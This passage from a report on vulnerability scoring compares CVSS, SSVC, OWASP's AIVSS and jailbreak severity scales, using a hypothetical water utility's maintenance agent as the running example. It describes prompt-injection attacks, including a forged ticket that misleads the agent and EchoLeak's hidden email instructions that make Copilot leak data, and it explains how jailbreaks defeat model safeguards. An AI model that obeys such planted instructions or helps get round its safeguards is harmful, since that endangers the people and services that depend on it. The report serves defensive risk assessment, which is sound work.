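That is the score for the worst vectors in the group, and the forged ticket is slightly milder. Each of the five classes of metric gives a reduction, which is the difference in score between this group and the next one down, multiplied by how far the vector lies towards that next group. The forged ticket lies 37.5% of the way to a group that scores 0.1 lower for damage to the agent, and 80% of the way to a group that scores 0.5 lower for damage to other systems. It is at the top of the other three classes, so their reductions are zero. The average of the five reductions is (0.375 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or about 0.09, so the final score is 9.2. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 4.0 to 6.9 are medium.

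Two more groups of metrics can change the score. The threat group has one metric, which records whether attackers have used the flaw, somebody has published a way to exploit it, or neither. The environmental group lets an operator change the base answers to fit its own equipment and set how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there. If nobody fills these in, the calculation uses the worst case, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

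Suppose most of the utility's pumps have a standby, so losing one does little harm. Changing the damage to other systems from high to low reduces the score to 8.7. If nobody has published or used a method of attack, it falls to 6.6, which is medium. The hilltop district has one pump and no standby, so the first reduction doesn't apply there, although the flaw and the agent are the same. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends making both adjustments. Published scores are usually base scores, because a supplier can't know which of its customers have a spare pump.

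### Why a critical score is not a high risk

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a section heading that the "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk", and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says the same. The base metrics don't measure how likely an attack is or how many people it would harm. The forged ticket would score 9.2 however many people the pump served.

In October 2026, two flaws came to light in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other website systems. Known together as PHP2Shell, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, according to Hadrian's *php2shell*. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that details leaked before the fixes were ready, and that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released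 its patches on October 21. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes a post by researchers at the security firm Wiz, who put the share of the internet affected at 70%.

On the day of the patches, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found reports of attempts but could not establish how many had succeeded. By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

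The score wasn't necessarily wrong. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, which the critical rating probably encouraged. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. On November 23, news broke of another flaw, phpAfterShell, that reopens the same attack path. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that if something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data could run code. Operators who had patched in October and considered the problem solved had to return to it.

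FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST updates the estimates daily, using a statistical model trained on past exploitation. If 500 flaws each have an EPSS of 2%, a defender should expect attacks on about ten of them within the month, though not necessarily on the defender's own machines. EPSS can't score the forged ticket, because a weakness in one utility's set-up has no CVE.

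Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how far essential services and the public depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions: track, track closely, attend or act. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw automatically to gain full control of a city's pump controllers, the decision would be "act". A utility with two engineers may find these decisions more useful than a list of forty flaws that all score above 9.

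### EchoLeak, scored twice

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee doesn't have to open it. When someone later asks Copilot a routine question, the assistant may retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data.

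Microsoft and the NVD scored the flaw differently, although both used CVSS version 3.1. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vector, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces the NVD's.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, complexity, privileges, user interaction | Network, low, none, none | The same |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
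| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Each answer has a numerical weight. The ease of exploitation is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

With unchanged scope, the NVD's impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, where 0.56 is the weight of a high loss of confidentiality. The two parts add up to 7.48, and CVSS always rounds up, which gives 7.5.

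Microsoft's answers also include a low loss of integrity, with a weight of 0.22. The combined loss is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.657. Changed scope brings in a different formula:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

Base score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3

Most of the gap comes from scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. Changing only the scope would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2. Both views of scope are defensible. The damage has spread if Copilot counts as a separate program, because the attacker has used it to reach data that the email and document systems protect. It has not spread if Copilot and the data it can read count as a single service.

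Both scorers also chose "none" for user interaction, although the attack only works once somebody asks a question. If the NVD had counted that question as interaction, its score would have been 6.5, or medium.

Such disagreements are common. For the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three specialists scored a random sample of flaws under version 3.1, with two of them scoring each flaw independently. They produced the same vector for only 8 of 69 flaws, or about 12%. This is a demanding test, because a difference on any one of the eight metrics counts as a failure. If two people agreed on each metric 77% of the time, and agreement on one metric were independent of agreement on the others, they would also agree on all eight about 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts have several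 months of training and that it double-checks every score.

Scores can also differ between CVSS versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7261* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives an earlier PHP flaw 9.8 under version 3 and 6.3 under version 4.0. The flaw affects only sites that have configured one feature in a particular way, and version 4.0 added a metric for such conditions. But that metric alone would lower the score by only about a tenth of a point, so most of the gap must come from different judgements about the flaw.

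Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), no evidence of real attacks existed and customers didn't need to do anything. CISA's SSVC entries, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), record no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. By the time customers read the 9.3 score, the flaw posed little or no risk to them.

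### Metrics that fit learned components badly

Under version 3.1, attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. Suppose a forged ticket fools the agent one time in twenty. If the attacker can send tickets freely and nobody notices the failures, sending 60 gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of at least one success. If an engineer responds to the first strange ticket, the attacker has only a 5% chance. The metric has two values, low and high, and neither records a success rate or the number of tries. Changing the value from low to high would reduce Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5, and the NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9. Version 4.0 splits complexity into two metrics, but neither records a success rate. An assessor can report the score together with the measured success rate and the number of attempts an attacker could make unnoticed.

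Scope is hard to judge for an agent because the damage depends on its permissions. Version 4.0 replaced scope with ratings of damage to subsequent systems, which is clearer, but the software firm that publishes the score doesn't know what each customer's agent can reach. If the firm assumes the worst, nearly every flaw in the agent will be rated critical. If it assumes a typical customer, the score will be too low for a utility whose agent can also edit the pump schedule. And because "High" is the top base value, the forged ticket scores 9.2 whether the agent can stop one pump or all of them.

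The threat metric is based on the assumption that an attack method is specific to one flaw. Even if nobody has published a forged ticket for this utility's agent, an attacker could adapt wording that has worked on other language models. The drop from 8.7 to 6.6 for an unreported attack may therefore be too large for prompt injection.

"Fixed" is the most misleading label. CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric for whether a fix exists, and Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak sets it to "official fix". Microsoft made the fix in a hosted service, so the CVE record has only a dash in place of the affected version, and customers can't confirm the repair by checking a version number. Suppose the agent's supplier then retrains the language model. The forged ticket worked in 40 of 200 trials before retraining and works in 2 of 200 afterwards, but a reworded ticket works in 30 of 200. The supplier has nearly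 eliminated the reported attack but left most of the weakness in place. A utility should therefore keep its successful test tickets, write new variants and run both sets after every model update. Scores designed for AI agents are meant to capture some of these properties.

### Whether models should have CVEs

CVEs determine much of the daily work of security teams. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2020) note that when US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean the ones in the NVD, all of which have CVEs. Scanning tools also look up CVEs for the software versions they find, so a flaw without one can easily go unnoticed. The team therefore considered, as a thought experiment, what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVEs.

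Spring and colleagues used CVSS version 3.1 to score a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent. This standard method of training neural networks repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Carefully altered inputs can force the resulting classifiers into mistakes. The researchers assumed the reasonable worst case for each metric. An attacker might act remotely and automatically, with no account and no help from a user. If the model steered a car, a wrong classification could cause a crash, so they scored scope as changed and the impacts on integrity and availability as high. The result was 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality. They thought this was probably unreasonable, suspected that CVSS was at fault, and suggested SSVC as an alternative.

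Under a strict reading of the rules, the flaw in gradient descent qualified for exactly one CVE, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method. Several analysts at the same centre preferred to classify it as a general category of weakness. No company owns gradient descent, and an organisation whose policy is to fix every CVE promptly would have an open entry for an unknown length of time.

The second version of the experiment gave CVEs to individual trained models. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt whose pattern hid the wearer from two widely used object detectors. A trained model is more like an ordinary product because it has a version and may stay in use for years. The advice can also be more specific, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make. But at the time, an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any of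 them, so every released model would have had at least one open CVE. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to AI models. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. It says the answer to both is almost always no. It compares a model to a database that leaks data because a website passes on an attacker's queries. The fault is in the website, since the database works as designed. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the result is a distinct file that users can identify and remove.

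EchoLeak supports NVIDIA's position, because the CVE names the Copilot product and Microsoft was able to fix the flaw. But a fix can sometimes lie in the model itself, as when Apple resolved a 2019 CVE by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The argument is also weaker when many products share a model. If one forged ticket fools the agents at a hundred utilities whose software comes from twenty suppliers, twenty separate CVEs could hide the common cause. An identifier for the model would reveal that cause, but only to utilities that know which model their agent uses, and many maps don't record this.

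CSET takes a different approach in *Securing AI*, where it considers how flaw disclosure should change for machine learning. Patches often fix a flaw only partly and may make the model slower or less accurate. Customers may have adapted the same base model in different ways, so a flaw in one copy may be missing from another. CSET therefore wants disclosures to emphasise ways to limit the harm, to inform users as well as suppliers, and to include a working demonstration where possible so that users can test their own copies. It also says that attacks on machine learning are brittle and have been less disruptive in practice than in the laboratory, but it wrote this before companies began connecting language models to email and maintenance systems.

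Most of this doesn't depend on who gets an identifier. The utility's contract could require the software firm to report any successful injection, supply its text for testing, and say which permissions to withdraw in the meantime.

### The vulnerability database under strain

The NVD was falling behind before anyone added models to it. According to the Inspector General, the NVD's contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and its backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The NVD took more than one working day, the limit the Inspector General considered reasonable, to process 34% of the flaws that CISA had newly listed as under attack. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

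NIST then stopped trying to analyse every flaw and now gives priority to those that meet set criteria. It no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one. It moved the backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The Inspector General had wanted less duplicated scoring and estimated that this could free about $800,000 over two years. But more users will see only one score, often from the company whose product has the flaw. NIST officials had warned that such scores could be biased, though the Inspector General says they provided no evidence of this, and for EchoLeak the supplier gave the higher score.

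In July 2026, somebody published a batch of invented flaws, many of them in SQLite, a database program built into many other products. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined the claims for the security company JFrog. One report cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines, and others named functions that didn't exist in the stated version. None of the demonstration attacks he tried worked. Of 55 advisories from the same account, 54 were fabricated. Several of the fabricated advisories had received scores as high as 9.8, and Red Hat, which distributes Linux, briefly gave one of them 10.0. Berger thinks a language model wrote the advisories. An AI-text detector also flagged them as machine-written, which is weak evidence, but the invented code makes the explanation plausible.

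No step in the process required anyone to reproduce the flaw. SQLite's lead developer wrote in a forum thread, *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), that MITRE did not contact the developers before publishing the entries. The entries were gone by August 4, after complaints from several organisations. MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). If so, it may also have rejected the one entry that described a real bug. Berger warns that a fake CVE could do more harm where an AI agent handles repairs, because the agent might make needless changes while trying to patch code that doesn't exist.

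In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The request contained 30 questions and had a deadline of October 13 (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). One was whether today's severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

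NIST is also building AI tools to do some of the analysts' work. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes one called V-etalon, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a presentation of early results from an AI agent that adds details to NVD entries. Such tools could reduce the backlog but may not make the scores more consistent. When the Inspector General's office extended its scoring test to an AI model, it found about as much disagreement as it had among its specialists.

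## Scores designed for AI agents and jailbreaks

The forged maintenance ticket's CVSS score of 9.2 doesn't depend on how many pumps the agent can stop. Newer scoring systems try to account for what an agent is free to do. Others rate jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards and let a user obtain help that the developer meant the model to refuse.

### How AIVSS works

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). It had expected to release version 1.0 that year (AppSec Adventures, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025), but version 0.8 appears to be the latest.

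OWASP starts from the idea that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. A passive reporting tool is already dangerous if an attacker can trick it into running database queries. An agent with the same flaw might read the data, work out what it means and email it to a competitor on its own.

The assessor takes the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates the agent on ten amplification factors. Each factor gets 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has it in a limited form and 1 if it has it in full. The last two columns of the table show the ratings for the water utility's maintenance agent, first when it issues work orders without approval and then when an engineer has to approve every one. These ratings are based on the assumptions that the agent can only create work orders, uses one fixed account and remembers nothing between tickets.

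| Factor | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | No approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone on critical systems | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Free text directly triggers actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
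| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Actions vary, with weak guards | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Full record of each decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can alter its own tools or code | 0 | 0 |
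| **Factor sum** | | | **4.5** | **3.5** |

The sum goes into two equations:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the number of points that the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score, up to a total of 10.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working method, and 0.50 if neither is true. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, reasoning that attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can copy and that AI can quickly turn a published description into a working attack.

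The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the operator has validated and can enforce. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same bands as CVSS, so a score of 9.0 or above is critical.

### The maintenance agent, scored twice

| Step | No approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gap (10 − base) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
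| Factor sum ÷ 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AARS | 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.349 | 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 0.272 |
| Base + AARS | 9.549 | 9.472 |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIVSS | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The approval step makes no difference to the final score. The ten factors together can add only 0.8 points to the CVSS base, so removing the agent's autonomy entirely lowers the score by less than 0.08. But the step could greatly reduce the expected harm to the utility. If the engineer caught nine forged tickets in ten and an attacker had only one try, the annual chance in the utility's list of scenarios would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the expected harm from 2,000 person-hours without water to 200.

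An assessor could also count the approval as a mitigation. A partial mitigation would lower the score to 7.9 (9.472 × 0.83), which is high, and a strong one would lower it to 6.3 (9.472 × 0.67), which is medium. OWASP's guidance on which multiplier to use is unclear. OWASP includes safeguards that nobody has validated against realistic attacks in its definition of a partial mitigation, but it also tells assessors to use 1.00 unless they can demonstrate that a mitigation works. If the utility has never tested whether its engineers notice forged tickets, one assessor could fairly report 9.5 and another 7.9.

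An assessor might even count the engineer a third time. If the engineer's approval is required, the attack arguably needs user interaction in the CVSS sense, which would lower the base score. The arithmetic doesn't prevent an assessor from counting the same person as a safeguard in all three places.

The mitigation factor also has odd effects at the extremes. Because the sum of base and AARS can't exceed 10, a flaw with a partial mitigation can score at most 8.3 and can never be critical. A strong mitigation can't remove more than a third of the score, even if it's a physical barrier that makes the harm impossible. OWASP set this limit because it believes agents will sometimes behave in ways that no validated safeguard anticipated. It describes the 0.67 factor as provisional and says it came from consensus among the designers.

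### Problems with the ten factors

Some of the factors overlap. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false entries in a database that a public-relations agent consults before writing. The agent gets 1 for context because it relies on the database, 1 for persistence because the false entries stay there, and 1 for self-modification because what it retrieves changes the information it uses. Three of its 7.5 points therefore come from the same database. The factors also overlap with CVSS, because an agent's access to other systems raises both the CVSS ratings for damage to those systems and the score for tools.

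A higher factor score doesn't always mean a more dangerous agent. Suppose the water utility lets its agent read pressure and vibration sensors across the network, to check whether a pump is really faulty before ordering it out of service. This should make forged tickets less effective, but it could raise the context score from 0.5 to 1 and the final score from 9.5 to 9.6. Giving the agent control of the whole city's pump schedule would raise the final score by the same amount, through the tools score. Similarly, an agent that fell for a forged ticket every time would get 0 for non-determinism, while one that fell for it only occasionally could get 1.

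The factors affect the score most when the flaw itself is mild. CVSS gives a score of 0 to a flaw that does no damage, but putting a base of 0 into the AIVSS equations for the unsupervised maintenance agent gives 10 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 4.4, which is medium. A harmless flaw wouldn't be scored in practice, but OWASP's examples include one that comes fairly close, in which an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no tools, and the flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1, or high, under AIVSS. OWASP says that when the scores differ like this, restricting the agent will do more good than repairing the flaw. That is often good advice, but it means the AIVSS score mostly describes the agent rather than the flaw.

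OWASP also warns that the scores are not evenly spaced. A rise from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent as much extra harm as a rise from 9.0 to 10.0, so OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. The equations are inconsistent with this warning because they average ten categories by dividing the factor sum by ten. This treats "limited" as exactly half of "full" for every factor and gives all ten factors equal weight.

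### Whether two scorers would agree

Experience with CVSS gives some reason to doubt that scorers would agree. In the Inspector General's test, pairs of specialists chose identical answers for only about 12% of flaws, the figure that 77% agreement on each answer would produce. AIVSS adds ten more factors to judge. At the same rate, two people would agree on all ten only 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰).

Most users don't need scorers to agree completely, and the effect of a disagreement depends on the base score. If one scorer's factor sum is two points higher than another's, their results differ by less than 0.2 at a base of 9.2 but by almost a full point at a base of 5.0. Scores will therefore tend to differ more for milder flaws, where the factors are supposed to be most informative, than for severe ones, where the factors hardly affect the result.

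OWASP's example of an attack on a water system shows how easily a score's severity band can change. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an autonomous water-treatment agent, which shuts off a city's supply. The CVSS base is 6.9 and the factor sum is 7.5, so the AARS is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26 and the final score is 9.2, which is rated critical.

Two of the factor scores seem inconsistent with OWASP's definitions. The agent gets 1 for multi-agent interaction because it coordinates with physical equipment, although the definition of a 1 refers to complex orchestration, such as swarms of agents. It also gets 1 for self-modification because it overrides its safety configuration, although an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5 under the definitions. A stricter scorer could choose 0 and 0.5, which would lower the sum to 6.0 and the final score to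 8.7, a rating of only "high".

### Whether the scores help to rank flaws

OWASP's ten worked examples give little support to its claim that amplification can significantly change the order in which an operator should deal with flaws. Only one pair changes places, when a cascade of failures between agents overtakes an impersonation attack by 9.4 to 9.3. Both scores are critical, so they are equivalent by OWASP's own advice. The number of critical flaws rises from three under CVSS to seven under AIVSS, with the other three rated high, so an operator who could repair only three of the ten would find it easier to choose them using the CVSS scores.

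The ranking can change more when agents differ widely. A flaw with a base score of 4.0 scores 5.2 in an agent with a factor sum of 2, and 9.2 in one with a factor sum of 9. A company with a dozen agents could use these scores to decide which to restrict first. The water utility has only one agent, so its factor sum will be similar for most flaws, and the AIVSS ranking will be close to the CVSS ranking.

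A better test would be to compare past scores with the harm the flaws later caused. OWASP plans to calibrate the mitigation factor once organisations have reported how well their safeguards work in practice. For now, the constants are based on expert opinion. This version draws on more than 1,000 public comments on the previous one. Such comments are a good way to find unclear wording, but they can't establish whether flaws that score 9 cause more losses than flaws that score 7.

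### Rating jailbreaks

In prompt injection, the attacker makes somebody else's agent misbehave. A jailbreaker is usually the model's own user, and the victim may have no connection to the model. If a jailbreak helps someone write attack scripts for pump controllers, it threatens every utility that has those controllers, including utilities that use no AI.

Developers of the most advanced models rely heavily on safeguards against this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that they set capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak removes some of that protection, so developers need a way to measure how much it removes.

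In November 2026 the Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by how much capability they give an attacker, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic had published a fairly detailed draft scale earlier in the year, and three of its four axes closely resemble the Forum's criteria.

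Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. The assessor finds a jailbreak's level by scoring it on four axes and adding the scores.

- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a specialist, or output that greatly speeds up specialists' work, with severe consequences if misused. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
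- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

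The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This restriction is useful because a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low ratings. It only partly solves the problem, since the developer may also have chosen the scores on the four axes.

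Anthropic wants the scale to give developers and governments a consistent way to discuss these risks. The need became clear in June 2026, when the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes the shutdown to an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks that was narrow in scope. A narrow jailbreak would score low on breadth but could still be rated high because of the other axes or the assessors' discretion. A published rating would at least have shown which axis or discretionary judgment the developer and the government disagreed about.

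### Ratings that change with time

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would be rated CJS-0.

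This makes sense for a developer deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard, but it could mislead a defender, because the rating doesn't measure how capable attackers already are. Suppose ten freely available models can write a working attack on the utility's controllers, and someone finds a jailbreak that makes an eleventh model do the same. The new jailbreak adds almost nothing, so it gets a very low rating, even though the utility is in more danger than it was when no model could write the attack.

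Another reason discoverability is uncertain is that other people may find a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. AI Frontiers describes research that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If jailbreaks are that common, a score of 0 for a confidential jailbreak may be too low.

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes another scale in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. Counting vendors is a useful addition because a company can largely fix a jailbreak that works only on its own models, but if the jailbreak works on every company's models, attackers can switch to whichever company is slowest to fix it.

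### Harm to dependent services

AIVSS and the jailbreak scales measure different things, and a weakness will often appear on only one of them. The forged ticket scores 9.5 on AIVSS but isn't a jailbreak in Anthropic's sense, because the agent is meant to issue work orders. A jailbreak that produces scripts for attacking controllers could be rated CJS-4 even if it involves no agent that the utility could score.

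Neither system counts the people who lose a service. Suppose the forged ticket works on the same agent at 100 utilities, and at each one it cuts off water to 10,000 people for four hours. The total harm is 4 million person-hours without water, against 40,000 for one utility, but the AIVSS score is 9.5 in both cases. The score would also be 9.5 if one of the districts contained a dialysis clinic, which can't treat patients without water.

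AIVSS gives some weight to effects on other systems. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything that a compromised agent can reach when they rate damage to subsequent systems in CVSS. But OWASP doesn't follow this instruction in its own water example, where it counts the loss of a city's supply as damage to the agent and rates the damage to other systems as "none". Rating the damage to other systems as "high" would have raised the base score.

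Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 are designed to block any request for help in sabotaging physical processes such as power and water, but the jailbreak scale has no separate axis for physical harm. Such harm can count only through the "severe consequences" in the top score for capability gain, or if an assessor decides to raise the level. An assessor at the water utility can add the missing information by writing the figures from the dependency map beside the score, as in "9.5; 10,000 people for four hours; same agent at 99 other utilities".

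### The case for a rough scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so that they can decide what to deal with first. The security industry took two decades to learn this about software flaws. Defenders of the AI scoring systems don't claim that the numbers are exact.

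The argument for using even a crude scale is strongest for jailbreaks. Developers can't eliminate them, and until 2026 there was no agreed way to describe their severity. A crude scale would help a developer with fifty reports find the five that need attention today, and confusing CJS-1 with CJS-2 would do much less harm than having no ranking at all.

The case for AIVSS is weaker, because operators already have CVSS and can adjust it to their own equipment. AIVSS would have to improve on that, and a system that rates seven of ten examples critical doesn't help much in deciding what to repair first. The ten factors are more useful as a checklist. The water utility can use them to ask whether its agent needs free-text tickets from the public and whether anyone could trace a bad work order, and the answers are useful even if nobody combines them into a score.

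OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, the decision-tree method, for agents, which it intends people to use alongside the scores. The tree may be more valuable than the scores. CISA's existing tree already counts public dependence, so the same flaw in the agent could lead to "act" at a utility with only one pump and "track" at one with plenty of spare pumps.

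## Ranking risks on a matrix

Scores and decision trees cover one flaw at a time. The water utility's managers also have to compare a forged ticket, an outdated forecast and a corroded main, which all draw on one budget. The usual tool for this is a risk matrix.

### How a matrix works

To build a matrix, an organisation divides likelihood and impact into a few categories each and gives every cell a label. The MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the British defence ministry, allows categories in words ("remote"), in rough quantities ("likely to occur once per year on one site") or in numerical bands. The assessor picks a row and a column for each scenario and reads the label where they meet. In the matrix from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the labels run from very low (VL) through low (L), moderate (M) and high (H) to very high (VH):

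| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **High** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **Moderate** | VL | L | M | M | H |
| **Low** | VL | L | L | L | M |
| **Very low** | VL | VL | VL | L | L |

The top two rows are identical, so an assessor who agonises over whether a likelihood is "high" or "very high" is wasting time.

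Governments also use matrices for whole countries. The UK publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment, which places each risk on a five-by-five grid. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these categories, among others:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
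| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once in five years, or in two years for attacks and other malicious acts. Because the periods differ, risks that are equally likely in any one year can get different scores. An accident with a 6% annual chance has a 26.6% chance over five years and scores 5, while an attack with the same annual chance has an 11.6% chance over two years and scores 4.

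A risk's position on the matrix can change greatly between editions of the National Risk Register. In the 2025 edition, the failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1 and a likelihood of 0.2–1%. *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), from the English county emergency planners Staffordshire Prepared, also placed it in the lowest impact row. The July 2026 edition of the register gave it an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%, the same cell as a pandemic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the higher impact to further analysis, which found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. Planners who relied on the 2025 rating were therefore seriously underestimating the risk.

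### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

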